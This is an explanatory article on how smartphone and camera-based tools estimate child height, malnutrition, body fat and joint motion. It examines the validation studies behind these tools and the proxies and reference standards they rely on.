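Mukherjee, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of a smartphone-based 3D imaging tool for height measurement*, tested a later version of the app at four health posts in Rautahat, a district of Nepal with high rates of malnutrition. In October 2024, they recruited 310 children aged 24 to 59 months. An enumerator scanned each child, then measured the child on a board without seeing the app's result.

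For the 261 children with both measurements, the app overestimated height by 0.3 cm on average, and 95% of the differences were expected to fall between −1.6 and 2.2 cm (the 95% limits of agreement). If the errors follow a normal distribution, about three quarters of the app's heights were within 1.2 cm, compared with about half of the scans in 2020. The two tests covered different children, but this suggests considerable progress.

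Board measurements showed that 94 of the children were stunted. The app identified 79 of them, a sensitivity of 84.0%. It also correctly classified 164 of the 167 other children, a specificity (the share of unaffected children whom a test clears) of 98.2%. The 15 it missed were all moderately stunted, not severely. The app's average overestimate of 0.3 cm pushed some children from just below the cut-off to above it, which helps explain why the app missed 15 stunted children but wrongly flagged only three others.

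The app was also more consistent when two enumerators measured the same children, with a typical error between them of 0.5 cm, compared with 0.7 cm for the board. When one enumerator repeated the measurement, the board did better (0.3 cm against 0.5 cm). An app that reduces differences between workers could be useful in a program with many of them. But the enumerators in this study were nutritionists with at least five years' experience, so the study did not test whether the app helps the less skilled workers Welthungerhilfe built it for.

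The app produced no height for 47 children (15%). The researchers blame faulty devices, but also note that the app is sensitive to the child's position and the background. A clinic would still need a measuring board for such children. The youngest children, aged 24 to 35 months, were the hardest to measure. Nearly a third of them lacked a usable pair of measurements, and among the rest, the app identified only nine of the 14 who were stunted. Fourteen children are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives little reason to expect the app to work well for children under two.

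The researchers also classified 109 of the 261 children as wasted, underweight for their age, or both. Of these, 38 were not stunted. The app classified 36 of the 38 as not stunted, and the researchers counted all 36 as correct results. The app also missed nine stunted children among the 109. A health worker with only the app would have had no warning about 45 of the 109, and better height estimates could have helped only the nine who were stunted.

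To find the others, the health worker would need a scale or an arm tape. The tape is the lightest of the traditional tools and already detects acute malnutrition, so a height app replaces the heavy board but not the tools that serve the project's original goal.

Five of the researchers were on the Child Growth Monitor team but did not take part in the formal data analysis. The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the study as part of its funding for the app.

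### An average error of half a centimeter in South Sudan

AutoAnthro, a competing system from the American company Body Surface Translations, estimates height and arm circumference from 3D scans. In an early test in the US state of Georgia, repeated scans were about as consistent as repeated manual measurements, although the estimates had systematic errors. Later tests in Guatemala, Kenya and China found lower accuracy. Leidman, Jatoi and colleagues then tested a new version during an autumn 2021 survey in a camp for displaced people in South Sudan, and reported the results in *Accuracy of Fully Automated 3D Imaging System for Child Anthropometry* (2022).

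The average error in height was only −0.5 cm, but the limits of agreement ran from −23.9 to 22.9 cm. The scans identified nine of the 40 stunted children and three of the 22 children with a low arm circumference. The scan and the tape gave the same arm classification for 77% of all the children, mainly because most of them had a normal arm circumference. A tool that classified every child as healthy would have agreed with the tape even more often.

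Some of these errors came from the survey conditions. Because of the pandemic, the company trained the survey team by video, and one developer could test the new version only on children aged about 10 to 16. Phones overheated, and the software sometimes mistook a caregiver in the background for the child, or an enumerator's arm for the child's arm. Some scans may also have been matched with the wrong child's measurements. Leidman and colleagues repeated the analysis without outliers and apparent mismatches, and the limits were still about 12 cm in each direction, which is more than the 7.4 cm between the median height and the stunting cut-off for a three-year-old boy.

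Experienced staff, in-person training and indoor scanning probably contributed to the much better results in Nepal. The restriction to older children explains less of the difference than one might expect, because AutoAnthro's errors were just as large among children aged 24 to 59 months as among younger ones. Both systems also failed to measure many children. In South Sudan, only 234 of 539 children had a usable scan that researchers could match to a manual measurement, and the success rate ranged from 4% to 81% across survey teams.

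### Classifying malnutrition from a photograph

Some developers have tried to skip the measurements and classify malnutrition directly from a photograph. The Spanish branch of the aid organization Action Against Hunger developed SAM Photo Diagnosis (SAM stands for severe acute malnutrition), and the company Kimetrica developed MERON. According to Kimetrica's *MERON API*, a user submits an image with some accompanying data and receives a malnutrition category or a weight-for-height z-score. Both tools were built for the goal that the Child Growth Monitor started with.

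Detecting malnutrition directly from a photograph makes sense because a wasted child often looks thin, which height alone doesn't reveal. But the approach still relies on proxies, because developers usually use a scale, a height board or an arm tape to decide which children in the training photographs to label as malnourished. A tool that reproduced those labels perfectly would still detect low weight for height or a thin arm, whatever the cause.

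A category is also harder to check than a measurement. In South Sudan, enumerators rescanned 64 children because the first result looked implausible. A worker can tell that a height of 40 cm is wrong for a three-year-old, but would have no such sign of an error if the phone showed only "not malnourished".

Leidman and colleagues reported mixed early results. SAM Photo Diagnosis was highly accurate in a study in Spain and Senegal, but body shape differed significantly between the populations. A tool developed for one population could therefore wrongly classify children with a normal build in another as malnourished. One of the researchers told Leidman and colleagues that machine learning could probably solve this problem, but that it was very expensive and required photographic conditions that could not be reproduced in the field. MERON was less accurate in its first pilot in Kenya, and as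 of 2022 its developers were recalibrating it with a larger dataset from several countries.

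## Body mass index and body fat estimated from photographs

Too much body fat raises the risk of type 2 diabetes, heart disease and some cancers. Doctors can't observe that future risk or weigh a patient's fat, so they usually start with a proxy that takes a few seconds to calculate. The body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters:

BMI = weight / height²

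An adult with a BMI of 25 or more counts as overweight, and one with a BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. Suppose a rower and an office worker are both 40-year-old men, 1.80 m tall and weighing 90 kg. Each has a BMI of 90 / 1.80² = 27.8, so both count as overweight. But the rower has 14% body fat (12.6 kg), and the office worker has 30% (27 kg).

Apps that estimate body fat from phone photographs could in principle tell these men apart, but they rely on a longer chain of proxies. Excess fat stands in for the risk of disease, and body fat percentage stands in for excess fat. Developers estimate the percentage with an X-ray scanner, then train a model to predict that estimate from photographs.

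The choice between BMI and body fat percentage can change whether many people are classed as obese. Affuso, Pradhan and colleagues (2018), in *A method for measuring human body composition using digital images*, studied 226 adults in Alabama and found that 34% were obese by BMI and 66% by body fat percentage, with body fat thresholds of 25% for men and 35% for women. Those thresholds are conventions too, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is right.

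### How a population statistic became a diagnosis

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who was interested in how weight is distributed in a population, introduced the ratio in 1832. According to *The Harmful Fetishisation of Reductive Personal Tracking Metrics in Digital Systems* (Sobey and Carter, 2024), he believed that it described populations and should not be applied to individuals. In 1972, the American physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues compared several ratios of weight to height in thousands of men. They found that Quetelet's ratio tracked body fat about as well as any of the others, and named it the body mass index.

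This gave doctors a reason to use the ratio to measure a patient's fatness. The World Health Organization adopted it in 1995, and it is now a routine diagnostic tool. Sobey and Carter point out that in some countries patients must lower their BMI before they can get certain treatments, including some reproductive care. Many health apps also track it. But the ratio can be far off for an individual, even though it follows fatness well across thousands of people.

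A commission of 58 experts set up with the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* tried to separate these uses. Its report, *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), recommends using BMI only to estimate health risk in populations, do epidemiological research or screen people for further checks. To establish that a patient has excess fat, the commission recommends that doctors also measure body fat directly or take at least one other body measurement, such as the waist alone or relative to the hips or height. It lets doctors assume without further measurement that people with a BMI above 40 have excess fat.

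These checks address the difference between BMI and body fat. The commission also distinguished excess fat from illness by dividing obesity into two conditions. A patient has clinical obesity if excess fat has impaired the function of organs or tissues, or substantially limits daily activities such as bathing and dressing. A patient with excess fat but none of these problems has preclinical obesity, which carries a higher risk of illness but is not itself an illness. Even a perfect measurement of body fat therefore could not diagnose clinical obesity alone. At least 90% of the commissioners agreed with each recommendation.

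A doctor who waits for signs of organ damage may treat a patient too late, a concern that *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) raises in its title. The commission partly addresses this by accepting drugs or surgery for some people with preclinical obesity whose risk is high. Doctors may also miss patients if they use BMI to decide whom to check, because it underestimates the risk for people who carry fat around their organs. A clinic that measured the waists only of patients with a BMI of 30 or more would correct some false alarms but would never examine the office worker.

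### Amazon's estimate from two photographs

Amazon's Halo fitness service, launched in 2020 with a wristband, a subscription and a phone app, had a feature that estimated body fat from photographs. Majmudar, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Smartphone camera based assessment of adiposity*, tested it at two American research centers on 134 healthy adults aged 21 to 76, with BMIs from 18.5 to 51.6. Staff photographed them in minimal, tight clothing, and a neural network estimated their body fat from the front and back views.

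Halo's estimates were checked against dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), the accepted reference measurement. A DXA scanner sends X-rays of two energies through the body and estimates fat from how much of each the body absorbs. Halo's estimates differed from the scanner's by an average of 2.16 percentage points. The 95% limits of agreement were −5.5 and +4.7 points, so a person with 30% body fat on the scanner could get a result from about 25% to 35%.

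Halo's estimates were closer to DXA than those of any other device in the study. Three bathroom scales that estimate fat by passing a weak electric current through the body had average errors of 4.5 to 5.9 points. The average error was 3.1 points for the BodPod, a sealed chamber that measures body volume by the air a person displaces. However, Amazon had trained its network on DXA results, while the other devices use their own equations and partly different models of the body. Majmudar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the comparison in Halo's favor.

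The study also reports very poor agreement between BMI and DXA (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This is weak evidence of how much the photographs help, because the statistic requires two measurements to give the same number, and BMI isn't a body fat percentage. A fairer comparison would have been with a formula that estimates body fat from height, weight, age and sex, but the study didn't include one.

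The errors also differed between groups. Overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled out across all participants, leaving a bias of −0.4 points, but the bias was −2.2 points among those with a BMI under 25. The typical error was 2.7 points for Black participants and 2.0 for White participants, although only 32 participants were Black.

Amazon paid for the study, and most of the researchers worked for the company. Amazon ended support for Halo on July 31, 2023, and the devices and app stopped working the next day. Fortune (2023) reported the closure as part of wider cost cutting, so the closure is not evidence that the estimates were inaccurate.

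### The scanner also estimates

DXA cannot measure fat mass directly. Majmudar and colleagues explain that it infers a three-dimensional mass from flat X-ray images. Magnetic resonance imaging measures the volume of fatty tissue, which is not quite the same as the mass of fat, and somebody usually has to outline the tissue by hand.

A more thorough method, the four-compartment model, combines body weight with separate measurements of volume, water and bone mineral. Zhou, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BMI*, cite a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for DXA compared with this model. But a 2026 review, *The Validity of Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis Compared to a Four-Compartment Model*, shows that the model's published equations give different body fat percentages.

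Zhou and colleagues, who work at Google, developed a photographic system called PhotoScan. Its errors against DXA had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Using the notation from the clinic example, let f be the estimate from the photographs, Y the DXA result and Y* the result of the four-compartment model. If the two errors f − Y and Y − Y* are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is

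√(2.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 3.3 points

If the errors are independent, about 95% of PhotoScan's estimates would be within 6.5 points of the four-compartment result, compared with 5.7 points of the DXA result. The difference is modest, but the errors may not be independent. If DXA tends to overestimate fat in people with a certain build, and that build is visible in a photograph, the network will learn to overestimate fat in those people too.

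### What the photograph adds to height and weight

PhotoScan uses a person's sex, height and weight as well as front and side photographs. Zhou and colleagues first trained it on 35,323 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using body outlines made from magnetic resonance scans. They then adapted it to phone photographs of 677 volunteers. To find out how much the photographs helped, they compared PhotoScan with a model that used only age, sex, height and weight.

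The model without photographs had an average error of 3.44 points, and PhotoScan's was 2.15. Guessing the group's average for everyone would give an error of about 6.5 points if body fat followed a normal distribution. Using height, weight, age and sex therefore removed roughly half of that error, and adding photographs removed more than a third of the rest. PhotoScan had nearly the same average error, 2.13 points, on 132 new people. Photographs help most with people like the rower and the office worker, for whom the model without photographs must give the same estimate.

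The older results from Alabama show a smaller benefit from photographs for adults. Affuso and colleagues' estimates made without photographs had a correlation of 0.86 with DXA. Adding body volume, calculated from the photographs, left this unchanged, probably because weight largely determines volume. Adding the shape of the trunk raised it to 0.88. In children, the photographs raised the correlation more, from 0.70 to 0.81.

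Zhou and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of 1,273 people by Ferreira and colleagues, in which a model's estimates from photographs were off by an average of only 1.56 points. Nobody had tested the model on a separate group.

A low error means less when the labels are unreliable. For *Multimodal AI for Body Fat Estimation*, ALDajani (2025) collected 282 photographs of men from Reddit, along with the body fat percentages the men had reported. Only 43% of the men cited a DXA scan, and some of the others may have judged their body fat by looking in a mirror. The photograph model's average error against these reported figures was 3.34 percentage points. ALDajani also built a model from body measurements, but it used data on different men, so comparing the two errors doesn't show whether photographs improve on measurements.

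Some developers use photographs to predict BMI, as in *Digital Scale* (2025). This could help where no scale is available, but it trains the model to discard useful information. If a muscular rower and a less muscular office worker both have a BMI of 27.8, a perfect model would return 27.8 for both, even though their photographs may show the difference in muscle.

### A consistent app that disagreed with other methods

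An independent test of a commercial app found much wider disagreement than the developers' own studies had. Sisohor, Ambegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application*, measured 49 adults with Spren's app, a BodPod and a professional electrical scale. The 95% limits of agreement between the app and the BodPod ran from about 7 points below the BodPod's result to 11 points above it.

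The app was nevertheless the most consistent of the three. Its typical error between two consecutive scans was 0.2 points, compared with 0.7 for the BodPod. This is probably partly because the app's other inputs (age, sex, height, weight and ethnicity) were the same for both scans, as were the lighting and the white background. Another study that Sisohor and colleagues cite found that darker or colored backgrounds raised an app's estimates.

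For women, the app's estimates averaged 3.9 points higher than the BodPod's, while for men there was no significant difference. The BodPod is imperfect, but the electrical scale roughly agreed with it for women, which suggests that the error came from the app. Using DXA as the reference would probably have given a similar result, because in the Halo study the BodPod and DXA differed by an average of only half a point among women. Spren doesn't disclose how its model works or what data it was trained on, so outsiders can't tell what causes the error.

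Sisohor and colleagues think such an app may still be useful for following one person over time under the same conditions. Suppose the office worker loses 5 kg. If all of it is fat, his body fat falls from 30% to 25.9%. If half is muscle, it falls only to 28.8%. An app whose error stayed the same from month to month could distinguish these outcomes even if both of its readings were too high. But consecutive scans of an unchanged body don't show that the error stays the same when the body changes. Only ten of the 132 people Zhou and colleagues followed for 30 weeks lost 3% of their weight, too few to settle the question.

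### From body fat back to disease

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their estimates helped assess insulin resistance, which is closer to the original goal. In insulin resistance, the body responds poorly to insulin, and the condition often precedes type 2 diabetes. They calculated it from fasting insulin and glucose levels. This is also a proxy, but it depends on a blood test instead of body shape.

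Body fat percentage correlated less strongly with insulin resistance than the simpler measures did. Its correlation was below 0.4, even when DXA was used to measure body fat, compared with 0.48 for BMI and 0.54 for waist circumference. One likely reason is that these figures combine men and women, and women naturally have more body fat than men without a matching increase in insulin resistance.

The researchers then trained models to identify people with insulin resistance from different sets of inputs.

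| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and BMI | 0.692 |
| The same, plus waist and hip measurements | 0.737 |
| The same as the first row, plus PhotoScan's estimates | 0.760 |
| The same as the first row, plus DXA results | 0.773 |

PhotoScan's estimates significantly improved on age, sex and BMI, and did nearly as well as the scanner. But they include where the fat is as well as how much there is. Body fat percentage, the number a consumer app typically displays, was among the least useful estimates in the model. The ratio of belly fat to hip fat was about nine times as important.

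It is also unclear how much better the photographs are than a tape measure. The researchers tested each set of inputs only against the first row, and only 47 of the 195 sets of measurements showed insulin resistance, so the difference between 0.737 and 0.760 could be due to chance. PhotoScan's estimate of the belly-to-hip ratio was barely more accurate than one made without photographs (average error 0.107 against 0.111). A waist measurement would satisfy the obesity commission's request for a second measurement, much as an arm tape can detect the thin children whom a height app misses.

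### When the same number becomes a medical claim

American law treats a body fat estimate differently depending on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which a company builds, describes or sells it. Software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" is not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies this rule in *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that it revised on January 6. It counts weight management as a wellness purpose, but not diagnosing or treating obesity.

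An app could therefore show the office worker "30% body fat" and a graph of his progress toward a weight goal as a wellness feature. Adding that 30% meant he was obese would be a medical claim, even though the photographs, model and number would be the same. Under the guidance, a wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual result, but it may not name a disease or call the result abnormal.

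The FDA decides what a product is for by looking at its labels, advertising, screens and functions. It no longer counts as a wellness product if its maker claims that it is clinically accurate or can replace an authorized device. A company can run a study showing that its app agrees closely with DXA scans, but if it advertises the app as a replacement for them, the app may need to meet the rules for medical devices.

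Under the revised guidance, if a product uses a sensor to estimate something like blood pressure and displays values that resemble clinical ones, the company must have validated those values. The guidance's examples don't include body fat, so it is uncertain whether this condition applies to photographic estimates. The law firm Covington warns more generally, in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), that the revision contains ambiguities. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA notes that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

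The purpose of an app can change even if its software stays the same. The University of Cambridge's *Body fat accurately predicted from AI-powered smartphone app* describes a research prototype that estimates body composition from four photographs. Roberto Cipolla, one of its developers, suggests that it could be "a form of pre-screening before seeing a doctor". If a company sold it in the United States to screen for a disease, that would be a medical use. Users can also change the purpose themselves, for example by looking up the threshold for obesity after a wellness app estimates their body fat at 30%.

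### A fairness test with a proxy of its own

Checking whether a photographic system works equally well for everyone requires data on how people differ, and those data can be proxies too. *Body Measurement Prediction Fairness* (Loosley, Seifoddini and colleagues, 2023) describes such a check for the online clothing retailer Zalando, whose system turns customers' front and side photographs into silhouettes, estimates their body measurements and recommends clothing sizes. The researchers tested whether the system worked worse for people of a certain gender, body shape or skin tone.

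They represented body shape by the area of the silhouette, adjusted for the height of the image. They chose this simple measure partly because a more complex model of shape might have introduced biases of its own. But area reflects size more than shape. A person with broad hips and a narrow waist can have the same silhouette area as a person with narrow hips and a large belly. If the system worked badly for only one of these body shapes, comparing small and large silhouettes could fail to reveal it.

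The researchers were more cautious about skin tone. They considered using the average brightness of the skin in each photograph but rejected it because brightness also depends on the lighting and the camera. Instead, four people with different backgrounds labeled the photographs by eye on a five-point scale. All four labels were within one point of each other for 62% of the images. Labeling was still subjective and took much more work than calculating brightness, but someone photographed in a dark room was less likely to be recorded as having dark skin by mistake.

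The test also used a substitute for the outcome customers care about, which is whether the clothes fit. The published results measure how far the predicted body outline was from the correct one. The researchers chose 2 mm as a cautious limit but acknowledged that they didn't yet know how large an error would change the recommended size, which also depends on the garment. Errors varied significantly with silhouette size and, in side views, with skin tone, but both differences were well below 2 mm. A search for combinations of traits found one group with larger errors, people with deeper skin tones in side views, but only under loose criteria.

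All these results come from a demonstration model, because the researchers did not want to expose weaknesses in Zalando's live system. The results therefore don't show whether the sizes real customers received were equally good for people of different shapes.

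## Motion capture systems checked against earlier motion capture

Motion capture records how a body moves, while the apps for height and body fat photograph someone standing still. Clinicians use motion capture to follow patients' recovery, safety engineers to study how people lift, and film studios to animate characters.

A motion capture system works in three steps. First, sensors record the movement. Infrared cameras may track reflective markers on the skin, or the person may wear motion sensors. "Markerless" systems need only ordinary video. Second, software fits a simplified skeleton to the recording, usually rigid segments, such as the thigh and calf, that meet at joints. Third, software or a clinician draws a conclusion from the skeleton's movement, for example that a patient walks normally or a worker risks injury.

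The last two steps both involve a proxy. The fitted skeleton stands in for bones that the sensors cannot detect, and its movement stands in for something like health or fatigue. Developers mostly test the skeleton, by comparing it with one from an older system.

### Fourteen cadavers

The lengths of body segments and the positions of joints are enough to calculate how far a knee bends. To calculate the forces on the knee, software also needs each segment's mass, center of gravity and mass distribution. Nobody can weigh a living person's calf separately, so the software estimates these values from measurements such as height and weight.

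Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024), in *The Cadaver in the Machine*, traced the estimates to two American studies. In 1955, W. T. Dempster dismembered the cadavers of eight older White men and measured the segments to work out the best cockpit design for Air Force pilots' range of motion. In 1975, Chandler and colleagues did the same with six male cadavers to improve protection against impacts. Both studies produced formulas for estimating a living person's segments from the outside.

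The formulas required the volume of each limb, which is awkward to measure. Later researchers avoided this by assuming that segments are rigid and equally dense throughout, and they validated their simpler formulas by comparing the results with Dempster's. This made his figures the ground truth. According to Harvey and colleagues, they remain so today, including in software from Vicon, a leading manufacturer of marker-based systems.

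Suppose a seated patient holds one lower leg out horizontally. The turning force the muscles must supply at the knee is the mass of the lower leg and foot times gravity times the distance from the knee to their center of gravity. If a formula estimates that mass at 4 kg, centered 0.25 m from the knee, the result is 4 × 9.8 × 0.25 = 9.8 newton-meters. If the patient's lower leg and foot weigh 5 kg, the correct figure is 12.25 newton-meters, and the software underestimates it by 20%.

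Errors like this probably differ between groups. Harvey and colleagues cite Durkin and Dowling, who found that body segments differ significantly by age and gender. Most formulas ignore these differences. Freezing also changed the density of the cadavers, so the formulas may not fit living older White men perfectly either.

Harvey and colleagues conclude that chains of comparison link even current systems to the cadavers. This is convincing for forces, but less so for joint angles, which depend on the segments' positions, not their weights. Angles are also subject to a different error, because skin, fat and muscle move over the bone and carry the markers with them. In the 1990s, researchers measured this error by comparing markers on the skin with pins fixed to the bone. These studies had 37 participants. Of the 33 whose sex was reported, 26 were male. Only two of the 37 were described as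 overweight, although the error tends to be larger in people with more or looser soft tissue.

### How researchers validate new systems

Harvey and colleagues searched for papers with words such as "error", "accuracy" or "validity" in their titles, added earlier work that these papers cited, and analyzed the resulting 278 papers. They distinguished three periods by the errors that most concerned researchers. From 1930 to 1979, these were errors in measuring bodies and estimating their segments. From 1980 to 1999, as companies began to sell marker-based systems, researchers studied misplaced markers, moving skin and inaccurate cameras. Since 2000, researchers have concentrated on errors in algorithms and on validating cheaper sensors.

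The table shows how researchers in the third period tested whole systems. Many papers used more than one kind of test.

| Test | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Agreement with an older system (concurrent validity) | 97% |
| Agreement between repeated measurements (reliability) | 31% |
| Performance at the intended use, such as telling patients from healthy people (construct validity) | 15% |
| Accuracy in different groups of people | 12% |
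| Consistency when conditions change, such as the distance to the camera | 9% |

The older system used markers in 90% of the papers, and 62% called their reference a "gold standard". Of the 29 papers that compared groups, 18 compared healthy people with people with a particular condition or medical history. Only four compared people by sex, three by age and two by body type or weight. One team that wanted to support stroke rehabilitation in Ethiopia tested its device against a Vicon system in San Francisco.

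These percentages describe published English-language papers on accuracy and validity, so they may not reflect what manufacturers do privately. One researcher screened the papers alone, but 97% is so high that a few misclassified papers would hardly matter.

### When two systems share an error

Concurrent validity has the same weakness as convergent validity: if two systems make the same mistake, they agree.

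Some researchers testing wearable sensors attach the reference system's markers directly to the sensors, so that any movement of the skin affects both equally. Suppose a patient's knee is bent by 60°, but the skin has shifted so that the markers show 55°. The table compares two new systems with these markers: a set of wearable sensors that shift with the skin, and a hypothetical system that measures the bones perfectly.

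| System | Measured angle | Difference from the markers | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 55° | 0° | −5° |
| Wearable sensors | 54° | −1° | −6° |
| Perfect system | 60° | +5° | 0° |

A concurrent validity test would favor the wearable sensors, although they are the least accurate of the three. As with the clinic visits, the test leaves out part of the true error, in this case the markers' own 5° error.

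Errors can also build up when a system that has passed such a test becomes the reference for the next test. In 2005, researchers compared GAITRite, a pressure-sensing walkway, with a Vicon system and found a strong but imperfect correlation in the time per stride. In 2017, another team tested sensor insoles against GAITRite, which they called a "gold standard". If a joint-angle system could pass by coming within 5° of its reference, the third new system in such a chain could be 15° away from the original reference.

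Researchers still check motion capture systems against earlier ones. *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors* tests the Captury video system against wearable sensors that other researchers had already validated. In ten healthy people, the two typically differed by about 12° at the elbow and by less than 8° at the shoulder, hip and knee. The comparison alone cannot show which system was wrong at the elbow.

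Sometimes two motion capture systems disagree and neither is wrong. *Clinical and instrument-based assessment of balance, gait, and motor functions*, a review of research on cerebral palsy, describes a study in which the markerless system Theia3D consistently showed children's feet pointing further down than a marker-based system did. The two systems define the ankle angle differently because Theia3D models the foot as two segments and the other system models it as one.

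Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to compare new systems with old ones. Measuring the bones directly requires pins or X-rays, and an ordinary stationary X-ray device can capture only a small part of a movement such as walking. Planta, Surbeck and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-plane fluoroscope to track joint kinematics during dynamic daily activities*, built one that moves with the knee and tested it on 16 young, healthy people. Because of the radiation, researchers usually do not repeat the same movement under X-rays, as *Determination of inter-individual differences in humeral head centre translations* explains, so they cannot easily check how much the results vary.

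Comparison with older systems is also useful for continuity. For example, a hospital with ten years of marker-based records needs to know whether it can compare a patient's new readings with the old ones, even if both are slightly wrong.

Agreement between two systems is also better evidence of accuracy when their errors have different sources. According to *A comparison of lower extremity squat, lunge, and hip hinge kinematics*, the main errors of marker-based systems come from misplaced markers and moving skin, while markerless systems depend on training images that people labeled by hand. A shared error is therefore less likely when a video system agrees closely with markers than when sensors strapped underneath the markers do. It is still possible, because soft tissue can hide the hip joint both from the person placing a marker and from the person labeling a photograph.

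### Human3.6M, CAESAR and SURREAL

Many developers of video systems test their software on a shared dataset instead of in a laboratory. In *Making Bodies*, Sloane, Jacobs and Moss (2025) examined what such datasets inherit from earlier motion capture. All three were also among the researchers who studied the cadavers.

Human3.6M, released in 2014, combines video with joint positions from a Vicon system. Developers use it to train and test motion capture software. Vicon's procedure for fitting a skeleton produced the joint positions, so software with a perfect score would reproduce Vicon's skeleton, including any errors. Because the procedure is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily check its assumptions.

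The dataset records six male and five female actors. According to Sloane, Jacobs and Moss (2025), in *The Measured Body*, they performed 17 scenarios, including eating and walking an imaginary dog. The dataset's creators assumed that the actors' range of BMIs provided a moderate variety of body shapes and different ranges of mobility. BMI is a poor proxy for body shape, as the rower and the office worker showed, and it does not indicate whether someone limps.

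The CAESAR survey of 2002 scanned civilians in three countries to represent the population of NATO. The survey included the United States because it had the largest and most diverse population, the Netherlands because it had the tallest, and Italy because it had one of the shortest. This is a sensible way to cover a range of heights, but it does not ensure the sample covers other differences, such as disabilities.

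The 2017 dataset SURREAL consists partly of computer-generated images of people. Their body shapes come from CAESAR and their movements from a Carnegie Mellon University database. That database lists 144 "subjects", but some are the same person in different sessions, and demographic information about them is not readily available. Generating more images from these sources does not add kinds of bodies or movements that the sources lack.

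The SURREAL paper looked beyond agreement with a reference and found that its software's performance varied with the clothes people wore. Sloane and colleagues established where the data came from but did not measure how much accuracy anyone loses as a result. To find out, researchers need to test the systems on people the datasets leave out.

### Tests on patients

Most tests still involve healthy people. *Video-Based Markerless Motion Capture for Clinical and Rehabilitation Biomechanics* (Delaplace, Piche and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 studies of video systems, and only about 19% included patients with conditions such as stroke or Parkinson's disease. The median study had 17 participants.

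Across the studies, the median difference from the reference was 5° to 6° when hips, knees and ankles bent forward or backward. Delaplace and colleagues compared this with a common benchmark for gait analysis, under which errors up to 2° are acceptable, errors of 2° to 5° are reasonable but require care, and larger errors are likely to mislead. They note that a clinician may be looking for a change of only 5° or 6° during a patient's recovery. Part of the difference, however, comes from the reference systems' own errors.

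Delaplace and colleagues warn that accuracy in healthy adults does not carry over to patients. Walkers and braces can hide joints from the camera, and tremors violate the software's assumption that movement is smooth. Many abnormal movements are also sideways or twisting, which video systems measure least accurately. These problems are good reasons to expect larger errors in patients, but the review does not compare average errors for patients and healthy people. It also leaves out commercial systems whose makers do not disclose how the software detects the body, including Theia3D and Captury.

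*Gait assessment using a 2D video-based motion analysis app in healthy subjects* (Doerks, Harms and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial tablet app with marker-based motion capture in ten healthy people and two people who had each lost part of a leg. In the healthy group, the app's estimate of how far a joint moved differed from the marker-based estimate by an average of 3.7° at the hip, 3.8° at the knee and 5.4° at the ankle.

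For the participant with an above-the-knee amputation, the app showed the artificial knee bending by up to 20° during the first half of the time the foot was on the ground, far more than the markers showed. On the other leg, the two systems agreed about as well as they did for healthy people. This is only one patient, but the person, room and camera were the same for both legs, so the app probably had trouble with the prosthesis itself. The markers are also more credible on the prosthetic leg than usual, because a rigid prosthesis has no soft tissue to shift them.

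*Biomechanics of Human Motion and Its Clinical Applications* summarizes a larger study by Wren and colleagues, which compared Theia3D with markers in 36 patients as part of research on children with a range of diagnoses. The typical difference between the systems was below 6° for many joint angles but higher for others, including hip flexion and rotation. It was also larger in patients with foot deformities, braces or walking aids. After the researchers removed any constant offset, the difference was below 8° even in these patients. A constant offset matters less to a clinician who follows one patient with one system, as long as the patient does not change braces or walking aids.

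The most favorable results also show the problem with shared errors most clearly. In *Inter-system reliability of markerless motion capture in older hip and knee patients*, Stein, Gschoßmann and colleagues (2026) filmed 15 hip patients, 13 knee patients and 13 healthy people with two identical Captury systems at the same time. The measurement error was at most about 2° for 32 of 36 measures of how far a joint moved. The gap between the two systems' measurements was not consistently larger for patients than for healthy people, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

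Both systems ran the same software. If the software measures a limp incorrectly, it will probably make the same error in both sets of videos, and the results will agree. Stein and colleagues state that agreement between the two systems does not establish validity. Both systems also measured less knee bend in knee patients than in healthy people, with averages of 58.0° and 67.4°. This is better evidence of validity, because a damaged knee would be expected to bend less. But the healthy group was about 20 years younger on average, which may account for some of the difference.

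Markerless systems seem to measure time and distance more accurately than angles. *Validity of AI-Driven Markerless Motion Capture for Spatiotemporal Gait Analysis* (Alammari, Schoenwether and colleagues, 2025) found that a markerless system gave valid results for stroke survivors at both comfortable and fast walking speeds. It advises caution only about stride width and the time spent on one leg.

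Some systems meant for medical use have not been tested on the patients they are meant to help. *Concurrent validation of OpenCap for identifying ACL re-injury risk factors* describes a phone-based system that could help identify people at risk of injuring a knee ligament again. All the participants were healthy, although anyone at risk of a second injury has already had one. Even in this group, the system's measurements of the knee's sideways angle differed from the marker-based ones by 6.1° on the right and 7.4° on the left. The correlations were still 0.97 and 0.91, because two curves that rise and fall together can be highly correlated even if one is consistently too high.

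### From joint angles to fatigue, falls and recovery

Even perfectly measured joint angles would be a proxy for what the user wants to know. Sloane and colleagues mention ergonomic scores that use joint angles to represent fatigue. Suppose two warehouse workers both bend forward by 40°. One is lifting an empty box for the first time that day, and the other is lifting a 20 kg box for the three hundredth time. A score based only on angles would be the same for both. Comparing the angles with markers could not reveal this problem, because the markers would also show 40° for both.

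In *The Measured Body*, Sloane and colleagues write that monitored workers could receive too few or too many warnings, which could affect their jobs or lead them to move in ways that suit the software. To check such a score, a developer would need evidence more closely tied to fatigue. Harvey and colleagues found one study that did something similar. It compared a system's estimates of muscle stress during lifting with how much effort people felt they were making.

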